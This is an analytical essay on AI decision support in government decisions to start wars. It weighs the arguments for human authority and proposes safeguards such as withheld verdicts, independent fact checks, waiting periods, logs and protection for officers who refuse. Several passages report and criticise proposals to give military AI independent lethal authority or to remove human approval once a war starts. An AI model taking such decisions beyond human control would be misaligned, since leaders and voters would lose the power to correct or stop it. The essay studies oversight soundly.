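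The ban on switching systems off is reasonable. A company can refuse a use before signing and leave human policy control intact, because the government knows the limit and can plan around it or buy elsewhere. But if the company could disable a planning system during a crisis, its executives might in effect make a No-Go decision for the country. They would have no authority to make that decision, even if they were right about the war.

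Contract terms are also only a small part of a supplier's influence. In Touchent's test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave opposite answers because of the models themselves and how their makers had trained them, and the difference did not appear in any contract. A government that refuses its suppliers' conditions would still receive advice that those suppliers had shaped.

The Pentagon's preferred term, "all lawful purposes", leaves the limits on military use of AI to the law. In principle, the law should set them, because legislators, unlike companies, are accountable. But the law sets almost no limits on AI advice about going to war. A president may ask a model whether to attack and follow its advice without ever telling Congress about the model's role.

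## Should people keep the decision if AI judges better?

The law leaves presidents free to follow a model's advice on going to war, so the case for human authority has to rest on reasons other than law. The failures of today's systems, such as false reports about a ship's cargo or answers that change from one run to the next, are good reasons for caution in 2026, but engineers are working on them. A government that kept the decision with people only because machines make mistakes would have to reconsider once machines made fewer than people do.

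Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, want the United States to develop "empowered military AI", which would make lethal decisions independently. They argue that people tire, forget and get emotional, and that next to an advanced AI the difference between Einstein and a village idiot will be too small to see. They accuse sceptics of confusing "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it", and would judge the AI by whether it beats the best human experts in complex simulated battles.

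That is a fair test for decisions within a war, which is what they are writing about, but it works much less well for the decision to start one. Suppose leaders are right about going to war 70 per cent of the time and a system is right 80 per cent of the time. Telling those rates apart with the usual statistical confidence would take about 150 decisions, so a country that faced one a year would need about 150 years. And when a government decides against a war, nobody finds out how the war would have gone. Simulated crises could supply thousands of cases, but their designers would have to decide what counts as the right answer. In Payne's games, for example, the number of dead had no effect on who won.

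"AI judges better" has a clear meaning for forecasts but a much less clear one for the whole decision to use force. The consultancy Rhombus Power claims that its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. If a future system could do this every time, explain its reasoning and never invent a fact, some reasons for keeping the decision with people would disappear, but others would remain.

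### War as an instrument of policy

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described war in *On War* (1832) as the continuation of policy by other means. If he was right, a war's purpose comes from what a political community wants badly enough to fight for, and neither military skill nor a perfect forecast can supply that.

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, says that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong". A general may understand a war's risks better than the president, but voters chose the president to decide which risks the country should take. In April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly pressed to extend the Korean War to China. Truman had the authority to refuse even if MacArthur was the better strategist, and he would still have had it if the advice had come from an AI with an excellent record.

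The people who suffer most from a leader's mistake may never have voted for that leader, and a right to be wrong is much less attractive to them. This is a strong reason to limit by law what leaders may do and to require them to listen to good advice. It doesn't do much to justify transferring their authority to software, because the people harmed did not choose the developer either. The right to be wrong also doesn't extend to facts, such as where the missiles are, so a leader ought to use the best available estimate of a threat's probability. The leader may still decide how to weigh a mistaken attack (F) against a missed one (M).

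A more capable system might learn those weights too, by studying what citizens say and how they vote. It could then predict what they would want more accurately than a president with a few pollsters. But even a perfect forecast of their opinion at one moment would not give citizens the chance to argue about a war and change their minds, or to vote out the person who ordered it.

Feaver's argument covers only elected leaders, and many of the governments buying military AI are unelected. Hill and Gerras point out that authoritarian rulers have an extra reason to want autonomous weapons, because soldiers might turn on them. That is a reason for everyone else to worry, because a ruler with such weapons might no longer need to persuade or frighten thousands of people into carrying out an order, some of whom may refuse.

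### Somebody to answer for the war

A state's own citizens and other countries expect the state to justify going to war. Erskine and Miller note that even Russia has tried to justify its war in Ukraine. Like Assaad and Williams, they worry that opaque software would make a war harder to justify. Military Strategy Magazine reports speculation that commanders may carry out machine-made strategies that are "incomprehensible, but valid".

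A chess player can sensibly copy a computer's move without understanding it, because both players already agree on what winning is. A president who followed an AI's recommendation to go to war without being able to understand it could tell a dead soldier's parents that the system had usually been right before, which is a reason to trust it, but could not tell them what their child had died for.

Future AI systems may explain their reasoning better than most politicians do. That would remove the problem of opacity, but nobody could hold the software responsible, because it can't resign, lose an election or stand trial. According to War on the Rocks, ordering a person into a position creates answerability but giving orders to an AI agent doesn't, so commanders must take responsibility for every authority and risk.

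Leaders often escape the consequences of their wars, too. George W. Bush and Tony Blair invaded Iraq in 2003, and both won their next elections. But Blair's majority in Parliament fell by more than half, and he later had to give evidence in public to an official inquiry. This is weak accountability for a war that killed well over 100,000 people, and it would be weaker still if leaders could say that the computer had decided.

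Sarah Logan, a contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection, argues that people can hold someone accountable without knowing how the AI works internally. She draws on the example of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose judges had to assess DNA tests they could not have carried out themselves. The judges also had American satellite images of mass graves, although the United States refused to disclose how it had produced the images.

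Logan draws three practices from the tribunal. The first is corroboration. Forensic findings carried weight because they matched survivors' accounts and shell casings from the execution sites. The second is contestability. In one trial the defence called its own experts to attack the DNA work, and the judges concluded that the challenge had only strengthened it. The third is authentication, or establishing where evidence came from. For AI advice, these practices might mean a separate source for each important claim, a rival system that argues the opposite case, and a record of where the training data came from.

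This is a good answer to the claim that leaders can never responsibly use a system they don't understand, but it is less helpful before a war than after one. The tribunal spent years examining past events, while a cabinet may have only days to judge future ones. The satellite images are also an awkward precedent, because the judges accepted them largely because of their source, and an American cabinet might trust its own software in the same way. Most importantly, a tribunal needs a defendant, and Logan's practices can help establish what a leader knew and did only if a leader made the decision.

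### Lost practice

Renic argues that leaders who hand over hard choices will lose the capacity to make them. He wants leaders to have a "tragic sensibility", an acceptance that foresight has limits and that force can't right every wrong. He says software that presents war as a solvable problem would discourage this attitude, because it steers people away from questions that have no solution.

There is some evidence from medicine that people lose skills in this way. *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study in 2025 of experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before they had AI, the doctors found growths in about 28 per cent of patients. Within months of its introduction, they found them in about 22 per cent when they worked without it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and spotting a growth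 is very unlike deciding on a war.

However, unlike doctors who perform hundreds of colonoscopies a year, most heads of government never start a war, so they have little practice to lose. They have also always relied on advisers. AI might even give them practice by simulating realistic crises for a new president to work through. Renic could accept this, because he is more concerned with leaders' willingness to ask what a war is for than with their skill at forecasting. He recommends keeping some "slack" in the process, meaning time for legal, moral and political argument that someone seeking efficiency would cut. He compares it to the spare capacity that global supply chains lacked when the pandemic began.

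Renic's argument is plausible but hard to prove. A very accurate system would weaken it, because the loss of human skill does less damage when the machine is rarely wrong. The loss would still matter if an enemy cut off the system, or if a crisis raised a question about the country's purposes that no forecast could answer.

### States that stop learning

Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis make a similar argument about whole governments. A state can learn, they say, by examining what it did and then changing its rules and procedures. Their example is the British inquiry into the Iraq war, which began in 2009 and reported in 2016. It found that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat and that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. The government then reviewed how ministers receive advice and challenge it. Erskine and Davis argue that a state that can't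 learn this way can't take in the international norms that restrain war, however strongly other countries condemn it.

They expect AI to weaken the ability in several ways. New software would disrupt the old lines of responsibility, at least for a while. An inquiry would reach a step where nobody could explain a model's answer. Governments might shorten or abolish checks on outputs that everyone had come to trust. And because models learn from past records, their outputs would favour what states have done before, which makes reform harder to imagine.

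Britain's record suggests that human institutions don't learn very reliably. In 2011, while the Iraq inquiry was still under way, Britain joined the intervention in Libya. A parliamentary committee later found that this policy, too, had rested on poor intelligence and drifted into regime change. Software might make learning easier in one respect, because investigators can rerun it.

Erskine and Davis claim that learning is necessary for restraint but doesn't guarantee it. Their worry about unexplained outputs would shrink if models became easier to interpret. Their worry about abandoned checks would grow as models improved, because a ministry has little reason to keep paying people to examine a system that has been right for ten years, even though an inquiry would need those people.

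### What an adversary can read

Erskine and Miller observe that a state judges whether a rival will attack by assuming that people on the other side are deliberating, feeling fear and sending signals in familiar ways. If software actually makes the rival's decision, that assumption is false and the signals may mean nothing.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President John F. Kennedy a long, emotional letter that hinted at a deal, then a harsher message the next day. Kennedy's advisers could tell that the first letter came from a frightened man. Kennedy understood Khrushchev's fear because he shared it, and he chose to answer mainly the first letter.

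A state could send a clearer signal than Khrushchev did by announcing that its software would respond automatically to any invasion, because the threat would not depend on a leader's nerve. Erskine and Miller accept that automated nuclear retaliation could in principle strengthen deterrence for this reason, though governments have shown very little interest in it.

If no leader can withdraw a threat, no leader can withdraw it after a false alarm. The rival would also have to believe the threat, and the most convincing proof would be to show it the software. But a rival with a copy could run it thousands of times to find the largest attack that would not trigger a response, which it could not do with a human leader. Greater accuracy would not solve this problem, because the software would be doing what its owners had designed it to do.

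### The human record

None of these arguments shows that people decide on war well. The Iraq inquiry said the British government had presented its intelligence with more certainty than the evidence justified. In July 2002, eight months before the invasion, Blair wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever."

A forecasting system might have helped with the facts. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons by the following March. Suppose a government had begun with a 0.9 probability that stockpiles existed. Suppose also that inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of finding nothing if there were stockpiles, and were certain to find nothing if there were none. The probability should then have fallen to:

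(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.73

That correction would have changed the decision from attacking to not attacking for a government whose threshold was 0.75. Embarrassment may keep ministers who have already promised to fight from making such a correction, but it doesn't affect software. The software would still have relied on the same informants' false reports, however, and a leader who had promised support "whatever" might have ignored the new figure.

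According to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, American intelligence had little influence on the White House's decision to attack Iran in 2026. Weeks before the war, the CIA reportedly judged that if Iran's supreme leader died, hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard might replace him. Intelligence officials thought Israel's plans for toppling the regime were "detached from reality". President Trump, encouraged by the quick capture of Venezuela's president, expected a fast victory. But the agencies had a great deal of influence on the timing of the first strike, because they reportedly located the supreme leader.

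The commentary relies heavily on leaks, and officials whose advice a president ignored have a motive to leak. Ignoring advice also does not prove that the decision was wrong, since a president may accept a risk that analysts would not. Still, if the account is broadly right, the White House already had good forecasts, and the president would have set aside a more accurate one from a machine too.

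Software might be better than officials at giving unwelcome assessments because it has no career to protect. The head of the Defence Intelligence Agency lost his job after the agency contradicted the administration by judging that the American strikes of June 2025 had set back Iran's nuclear programme by months, not years. RUSI believes he was removed more for the contradiction than for the leak that made it public. But a government that can dismiss a general can also replace a model or rewrite its instructions, probably with less publicity.

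Taking away leaders' power to ignore good advice would give the final decision to whoever built and maintained the AI system, and voters could not remove them. If a legislature insisted on hearing the CIA's doubts before a war, it would address the same failure and leave the decision with people who have to answer for it.

More data doesn't always lead to better judgment. Renic blames America's reliance on body counts in Vietnam partly on a belief that the war would follow a formula. The counts gave little indication of how long the North Vietnamese were willing to fight.

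### More options and less fatigue

Karina Vold, a philosopher who also wrote for Erskine and Miller's collection, makes a more modest case for AI in the war-room. She says she is playing devil's advocate, and she lists possible benefits without claiming they outweigh the risks. She proposes that software support senior commanders but never choose for them. These commanders tell political leaders what force could achieve.

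Vold starts from the premise that commanders rely heavily on intuition. Interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers found that they made key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. She wants AI to sharpen this intuition. War Room's *Beyond Intuition* introduces the views of Hill and Gerras, who argue instead that human intuition is not essential.

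AI could help commanders plan under pressure. A 2023 US Army handbook lets a commander who is very short of time have the staff develop only one course of action, often chosen by instinct. Vold suggests that software could compare many plans against the terrain, the weather, the forces available and the civilians nearby, and then rank them. The commander could then consider several plans instead of one. Software could also draw diagrams of how the parts of a situation affect one another, which may help a commander picture what might happen next.

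This would be a gain if the software also offered options other than attacks. Renic warns of action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing, which makes goalkeepers dive at penalties when they might do better to stand still. A longer list of strikes could strengthen that bias, and the ranking would still depend on the values built into the scores.

Vold's other suggestion is a smart watch or ring that could track sleep, heart rate and reaction times, and warn its wearer of exhaustion. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush's advisers met with eyes puffy from lack of sleep. According to the army handbook, tired commanders begin to leave important points out of their guidance. Vold recognises that such monitoring could feel like surveillance and says it should be voluntary. The data would also be valuable to foreign spies, because it would show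 when a president was least able to think. A simpler remedy is often available, because a leader who is considering starting a war can usually sleep before deciding.

The research on intuition that Vold cites weakens the argument that people are skilled at deciding whether to use force. Good intuition is specific to one kind of task and needs a lot of practice with clear feedback. A commander may plan hundreds of operations and exercises, but hardly anyone gets that sort of practice at starting wars. People who want leaders to keep the decision would do better to base their argument on leaders' authority and accountability than on leaders' instincts.

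### The argument from speed

Hill and Gerras also argue that in a fast war, people who must approve every decision will create bottlenecks and then take risky shortcuts to clear them, an argument that does not depend on machines being wiser than people. They also expect Russia and China to build empowered systems for fear of falling behind, whatever the United States does.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes further in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He imagines thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, fighting alongside millions of software agents that attack and defend computer networks. He argues that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even in a supervising role, will lose. Before the war, officers would write down the commander's intent, including any moral limits, in a document perhaps tens of thousands of pages long,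 and the machines would then fight on their own.

Lacey expects people to be useless within seconds of the first shot, but he still wants a person to decide whether to fire it. Because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before, he writes that the decision to start such a war "must remain human". He would, however, let machines defend themselves without fresh authorisation, since a country might otherwise lose the first battles before its president could decide anything.

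A calculation shows why the two cases differ. Suppose that a threat has a 0.6 probability of being real, and that F and M are both 100. Attacking now has an expected loss of 40. Waiting a day would bring new evidence that is right 90 per cent of the time. Let q be the probability that a real attack arrives before the evidence does. If the government waits and then follows the evidence, its expected loss is:

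100 × 0.6q + 10 × (1 − 0.6q) = 10 + 54q

Waiting is better as long as its expected loss is below 40, which means q must be below about 0.56. For a missile seconds away from a ship, q is practically 1, so waiting is foolish and speed has great value. For an army that has sat across the border for a month, q over the next day might be 0.02. The expected loss from waiting is then about 11, and speed has almost no value.

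The figures leave out the advantage of surprise, which a government may lose by waiting. Israel's cabinet faced this problem in May 1967, after Egypt moved its army into Sinai. The ministers split evenly on whether to attack, and they waited, although their generals warned that more people would die with each day of delay. A week later the cabinet voted for war, and Israel won in six days. A stronger enemy might have taken advantage of the delay, but Israel had more time than its generals thought.

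Taking more time can also change the decision. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the missile sites. After several days of argument, they chose a naval blockade. They believed there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, but there were more than 40,000, some with tactical nuclear weapons. An AI using the same estimate could have recommended an air strike within a second, and it would have misjudged the consequences.

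A rival's faster machines do little to change this. If a neighbour can attack in seconds, a government needs defences that respond in seconds and forces that can survive a first strike. Starting a war in seconds would help only if striking first were the only way to survive. A country in that position would be safer if it hid or dispersed its weapons, so that its leaders could wait for better information.

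Lacey's plan also gives political leaders no way to change their aims once fighting starts, if the commander's intent is the last order. Governments often change their aims during a war, as the United States did in Iran. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* argues that politics and the use of force influence each other throughout a war. Lacey is probably right that approving every shot would be too slow. But an order to stop the whole campaign is a single decision, and a system could obey it without waiting for approval at any other time. If war at machine speed leaves little chance to correct a mistaken start, governments have a reason to take longer deciding whether to start one.

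### An objection that must be answered

These arguments support a rule under which AI could object to a planned use of force but never authorise one. It might object, for example, that the claim about the launchers came from a single source, or that nobody had estimated the risks of waiting. The leader would have to answer the objection before going ahead, but could still decide to use force.

This rule would use the machine's strengths. The machine doesn't get tired or fear for its job, and it can check an assumption that everyone in the room shares. The leader would keep the authority to decide and would have to state a reason, which voters and later inquiries need. The rule would also limit the damage from sabotage. A rival who secretly corrupted the software could cause delay and confusion, but couldn't start a war or stop the country from defending itself.

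An AI's objection to using force must not become a veto. A veto would give the machine the No-Go decision, and a decision not to fight can lead to as many deaths as a decision to fight. A small country whose software blocked it from resisting an invasion would have lost human policy control just as much as a country whose software had started a war.

Even without a veto, the rule can lead leaders to abandon justified attacks. Suppose that leaders would otherwise order 100 attacks, of which 40 would be mistakes. The AI objects to 28 of the mistaken attacks and 12 of the 60 justified ones. If leaders cancel half of the attacks in each group, they avoid 14 mistakes and abandon 6 justified attacks. If F is the harm from a mistaken attack and M the harm from abandoning a justified one, the rule prevents 14F of harm and causes 6M. It therefore does more good than harm unless M is more than about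 2.3 times F. Because the AI's objections can only discourage attacks, a government that is already too reluctant to use force would become more so.

In April 1994, as the genocide in Rwanda began, the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. Around 800,000 people died in roughly 100 days. Nobody had proposed a war for a machine to object to, so the rule would not have applied when governments made one of the worst decisions of the decade.

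The obvious fix is to let the AI object to inaction too, and to require leaders to answer those objections. But that could push a leader to attack partly to avoid blame for ignoring a warning. The danger is smaller if the objection describes the likely harm from staying out without recommending force, because a leader can then respond in many ways. In Rwanda in 1994, the response could have been to send more peacekeepers or to jam the radio station that was urging people to kill. American officials considered jamming it but decided against it, partly because of the cost. If the rule had covered inaction, they would have had to weigh that cost against an estimate of how many people were about to die.

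## Procedures that keep AI advice from becoming the decision

If leaders must answer an AI's objections before using force, they do so when they have nearly decided. Most other proposed safeguards work earlier, governing what leaders read, who has checked it and how long they have to think. Researchers and officers usually support these proposals with arguments rather than trials, and the closest experiments come from civilian settings.

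### Estimates and options

An easy first step is to stop the software from recommending "go". At the border, it might instead report a 0.7 probability that the neighbour will fire at least one missile into the country within seven days, based on one satellite pass this morning and two messages intercepted yesterday. This wording keeps the values of F and M out of the software, states which event the probability refers to and, like Petrov's screen, shows how little evidence there is.

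If a system withholds its verdict, leaders have to weigh the information themselves, which takes time. Staff can also reintroduce a verdict through presentation, for example by printing a figure of 0.7 in red. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) ask designers to present outputs in a form people can interpret, without irrelevant detail. They report no trial of a system that withholds its verdict.

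In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy briefs from an Australian National University (ANU) project, Erskine also recommends warnings inside the software that remind users of its limits. These would cost little, but people stop noticing a warning they see every day. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, people in a hurry also bypass warnings they have noticed.

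Another safeguard is to require every list of options to include one without force, with its own estimate of losses. Otherwise, software may compare thirty ways to attack and leave out alternatives such as moving the air defences. The requirement adds a few hours of staff work and is easy to meet badly, because officers who want a strike can write three pages on it and only a line on waiting. A separate team with the same software and deadline would probably write a more serious alternative.

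The closest evidence for always including a peaceful option in leaders' briefs is that models sometimes chose "None of the above" when Jensen and colleagues offered it. The experiment tested only models' choices, so it doesn't show whether leaders would use less force if they were always given a peaceful option.

### Judging first

People can also write down their own estimate, with reasons, before they see the AI's, which is meant to reduce anchoring on its answer. Amoroso and colleagues add that people tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is. An officer can see a list of targets at once but may need an hour to find the reasons to reject one of them. An officer who has already written "probably an exercise" has at least one other answer to compare with the AI's.

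In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three procedures for limiting reliance on AI advice, with 199 people who used an AI to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only on request. As a group, people using these procedures were less likely to follow bad advice than people who were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the procedures that worked best, so busy officers might look for ways around them.

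Choosing ingredients is very different from deciding to go to war. The West Point experiment was closer to that decision, and in most rounds participants answered before seeing the advice. Some cadets and civilians still followed wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't measure how much worse participants would have done without answering first.

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice also fails when the AI raises the alarm, because whoever receives the alert already knows the AI's assessment. But a head of government can still decide, before hearing the probability, how bad a mistaken attack would be compared with a missed one. That decision sets the threshold for using force and makes it harder to lower later to fit the reported probability.

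### Checking the facts

Most cases for using force depend on a few facts, such as what a ship is carrying or whether the launchers are loaded. Under this safeguard, people outside the team that used the AI check those facts against sources the system has not used. One of the briefs in Erskine's collection, by the political scientist Yee-Kuang Heng, proposes a permanent "challenge function" to question AI-assisted intelligence. Heng wants governments to set it up in normal times, since a team formed during a crisis would have to learn the system while questioning its output.

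Testing an AI tool does not verify any particular fact it reports. SIPRI (2026) concludes that governments buying military AI need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. But even if a ministry tested a system thoroughly and found it right 95 per cent of the time, the cargo report on its desk could still be among the 5 per cent that are wrong.

These procedures take time, perhaps more than leaders have in a nuclear crisis. A missile typically arrives in less than 30 minutes, and supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more of that time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system may raise a rare false alarm, and because acting on one would be catastrophic, somebody has to verify each warning. To use invented figures, if the software saves four minutes and verification takes six, leaders have two minutes fewer than before.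 The researchers give no timings of their own, and a check that took less time than the software saved could still leave leaders better off.

### Waiting

One safeguard is a minimum time for human decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that American law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt.

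A five-second pause might stop someone from pressing a button by reflex, but it is too short to check anything. The Cove, an Australian Army discussion site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on a target recommendation from a system the commander did not build and cannot fully audit. Even ninety seconds is too short to get a new satellite image.

A decision to start a war needs a minimum waiting period of hours or days. As the earlier calculation showed, waiting a day for better evidence makes sense unless an attack is likely to come first. A rule could require a day's wait except when an attack is under way or about to arrive. A leader who is eager to fight could abuse that exception by claiming that the case is urgent. Having someone other than the author of the attack plan confirm the urgency would help a little.

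Delay can also encourage an enemy to attack. In a brief for the ANU project, the AI researcher Osonde Osoba imagines a state whose procedures for overseeing AI slow its decisions and so weaken deterrence. A neighbour that expects a two-day debate might try to seize the border towns within a day. This hypothetical case is a better argument for exempting self-defence from the wait than for dropping the wait when one's own side would strike first.

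Nobody knows how long the minimum should be, but research could help. In another of the ANU briefs, Renic suggests putting decision-makers through virtual-reality exercises at different speeds to see when they stop reasoning about ethics or stop overriding the machine. The brief gives no results, but even a rough finding, for example that officials stop asking about alternatives when they have less than an hour, would be a better basis for a rule than a guess.

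### Keeping a record

A useful log would show who used the system and what they asked, which version answered, what sources it used, who changed the wording, and who relied on the result. It would help investigators find the step where a report like the one on the Chinese ship went wrong.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends that the Pentagon keep such logs, along with the reasoning that models write out before answering. It also recommends naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Naming one person makes it harder for those involved to blame one another, but that person may be a junior officer who had two minutes to decide and no access to the data.

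A log can record a model's answer without explaining it, and the model's written reasoning may differ from the process that produced the answer. This is presumably why Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest requiring suppliers to provide "faithful" reasoning. Buyers could write this requirement into a contract, but it would be harder to verify that suppliers had met it.

Logs of AI use cost little to store but are hard to keep secret, and foreign spies would want a record of everything a president asked before a war. Logging may also make officers more afraid to overrule the AI. Investigators tend to read a log after the attack, so it mostly helps with the next decision.

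### Training and certification

CSET recommends that people who use decision-support systems in lethal operations pass examinations for an official qualification. Whole units would also renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Commanders would decide when, where and in what context their staff may use a system. Each unit would have a Responsible AI Officer, a role modelled on the services' existing safety programmes, to report mishaps and teach others about them.

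The repetition matters because the software and its surroundings change. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that an AI system can be ready when a force deploys it and become "un-ready" later. A unit might have to requalify whenever the supplier replaces the model. If updates are frequent, users might spend a lot of time taking exams, or commanders might start granting exceptions.

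The content of training matters as much as its frequency. Amoroso and colleagues want training to make officers sceptical, because an officer who knows how to operate the system may still accept any advice that confirms an existing belief. In her ANU brief, Jenny Davis asks for "experts-in-the-loop", meaning senior officers and intelligence specialists with some technical training, because she thinks technicians alone are not enough. A specialist who has studied a neighbouring country's army for twenty years is more likely than a technician to remember that it moves its launchers every spring.

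The evidence for training is mixed. In the West Point experiment, knowledge of AI did not predict which participants followed wrong advice. CSET recommends its certification cycle, but there seems to be no published comparison of certified and uncertified users making decisions about force.

An older CSET brief, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, suggests involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. This is more practical than an exam, which heads of government are unlikely to take. A minister who has seen a model give two different answers to the same question during testing is more likely to ask for a second run in a crisis.

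### Refusing

The last safeguard protects people who reject the machine's advice or refuse to sign a report based on it. They would still have to obey a lawful order to attack. Without this protection, fear of blame makes people more likely to accept the advice, as Amoroso and colleagues also argue.

A written right to refuse AI advice may not be enough. According to press reports that Amoroso and colleagues cite, Israel's Habsora system helped raise a targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. An anonymous source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. If so, each refusal lowered the count by which someone was judged, even if the rules allowed it. These are anonymous accounts of a secret process, but the incentive they describe would be a problem in any army.

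Superiors therefore have to change what they reward. They could examine a sample of approvals as closely as they examine refusals, and judge both by what the officer could have known at the time. Some refusals protected this way will be wrong, and people may die because of them.

American aviation has a partial precedent for protecting people who speak up. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if pilots report them promptly. Pilots have sent in well over a million reports, which suggests that people speak up more when it is safe, though admitting an error afterwards is easier than stopping a colonel's attack.

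### Where the packages differ

Erskine's collection is the only one of the main packages chiefly about going to war. It came out of a 2022–2025 project funded by Australia's defence department, and its researchers do not all agree. Davis would prohibit automated decisions to resort to force, while Deeks would have governments set out when the law allows them and hesitate to use any system that is no more accurate than people.

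Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of lawyers, engineers, ethicists and others to advise leaders while they decide whether to use force. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator, like those for nuclear technology, to make sure that experts assess a system's risks and reassess them when it changes. A regulator seems the safer choice because it could ban a faulty tool without taking a position on the war, whereas a body that had advised on the war would later be judging its own work.

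Amoroso and colleagues propose "extended meaningful human control", which requires the person who receives AI advice to be able to assess whether the AI has read its data correctly, form an informed judgement of its recommendation, estimate the effects of acting on it, and filter what the AI supplies. Someone who approves every strike but has no time to do this does not meet the requirement. The three researchers would like a treaty, but they expect little from one at present and would settle for national doctrine and military manuals.

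This is the most demanding standard of the four, and it would rule out a decision made in ninety seconds based on a system nobody can audit. But it was written for military operations and tests control over advice, so a president could understand a forecast perfectly and meet every condition without having worked out what the war is for.

CSET's proposals rely less on law than on what each unit does, so a commander could start immediately. Osoba adapts practices from private companies into a minimal governance standard for military organisations. The aim is a culture of accountability in which people combine technical knowledge with practised judgement. Erskine and Miller think this would also make a state's decisions more legitimate abroad. Osoba also recommends regular exercises in which a team attacks the decision process to find its blind spots. The standard is minimal, partly because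 of concern about delay, and a culture is hard to inspect, so a ministry might adopt the standard on paper and change very little.

These procedures are much easier to make time for in a decision about war than in targeting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. Four ten-minute reviews of 1,000 targets would take about 667 hours, or 28 people working for 24 hours. A government decides whether to start a war perhaps once in a decade, so it could spend 667 hours on the decision.

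### Putting the choices in earlier

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, think most safeguards come too late. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, they argue that by the time a person must decide whether to approve a strike, software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little choice. Having people approve every earlier step would lose the speed that made the software attractive.

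They would instead build the commander's intent into the software. Their model separates a system's behaviour into slow-changing components, such as the mission's aims and policy limits, and fast-changing ones, such as reactions to local events. A weighting function preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones according to risk and circumstances. For example, a drone might change its route freely but never cross a border. The article is an opinion piece and reports no test.

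They are right about the timing, because a minister who first hears of a boarding when the helicopters are in the air has a much harder decision than one who hears the day before. But their remedy of building a leader's intent into the software suits a mission whose aim is settled. Whether to use force at all is partly a decision about the aim, and a leader may change that aim overnight because of a telephone call. Building in last month's intent would be another way of deciding in advance, with the same risk that a rule stays in force after the reasons for it no longer apply.

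In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, proposes spreading human control over the whole process. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop talking about humans in the loop, because whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but is only supervising if it covers speed alone. The phrase also sets no standard for what the person does, so even someone asleep at the controls would count as in the loop.

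It also puts the blame on the last person involved. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely. Similarly, if the military punished an analyst for believing a chatbot, the next analyst would still be using the same system.

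DiNapoli calls control meaningful when a person can understand a system's outcomes and shape them. People can exercise this control when they design and test the system, operate it or supervise it. Less control at one stage requires more at another. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets leaves its operator almost no time to act, so most of the control has to come from the engineers who programmed and tested it. The International Committee of the Red Cross has questioned whether such early control is enough if there is little or none when the weapon fires.

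The argument concerns targeting, and the trade between stages does not work for a decision on war. Engineers can test for years whether software recognises a launcher, but they can't settle what a future government should fight for. DiNapoli also rejects definitions of control that always require an ability to intervene, because many states already use defences that act too fast for a person to do so. Control without that ability may be acceptable for a gun that fires at rockets, but it is too weak for human policy control, which includes the power to stop.

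### One boarding, from alert to order

Suppose that at 6 a.m. a navy's software flags a freighter that will stay within reach for another 30 hours. It reports a 0.6 probability that the ship is carrying rotors for uranium centrifuges, based on one cargo list and one intercepted call, and gives no advice on boarding. The log stores the question, the answer and the model version. The duty analyst, who is certified on the system, knows that only four in ten alerts at this level were correct when the system was last certified, so starts from a probability of 0.4.

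At 7 a.m. a second analyst, an expert in nuclear smuggling, receives the raw documents for five ships without being told which one the software flagged. This expert thinks the rotors are more likely for industrial pumps and writes down a 0.2 probability that they are for nuclear use. The staff report both figures and use 0.3 for planning.

Checkers then look for evidence that the software has not used. They find that an ally's report, which seems to confirm the nuclear cargo, came from the same cargo list and so adds no new evidence. They ask customs officers at the loading port for photographs of the crates. Meanwhile, one team plans a boarding and another plans alternatives, including an inspection at the next port. A warship usually needs the consent of the state where a merchant ship is registered before boarding it on the high seas, so the port inspection is legally simpler as well as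 peaceful. A military lawyer refuses to endorse the boarding plan because it rests on one document, and is not penalized for refusing.

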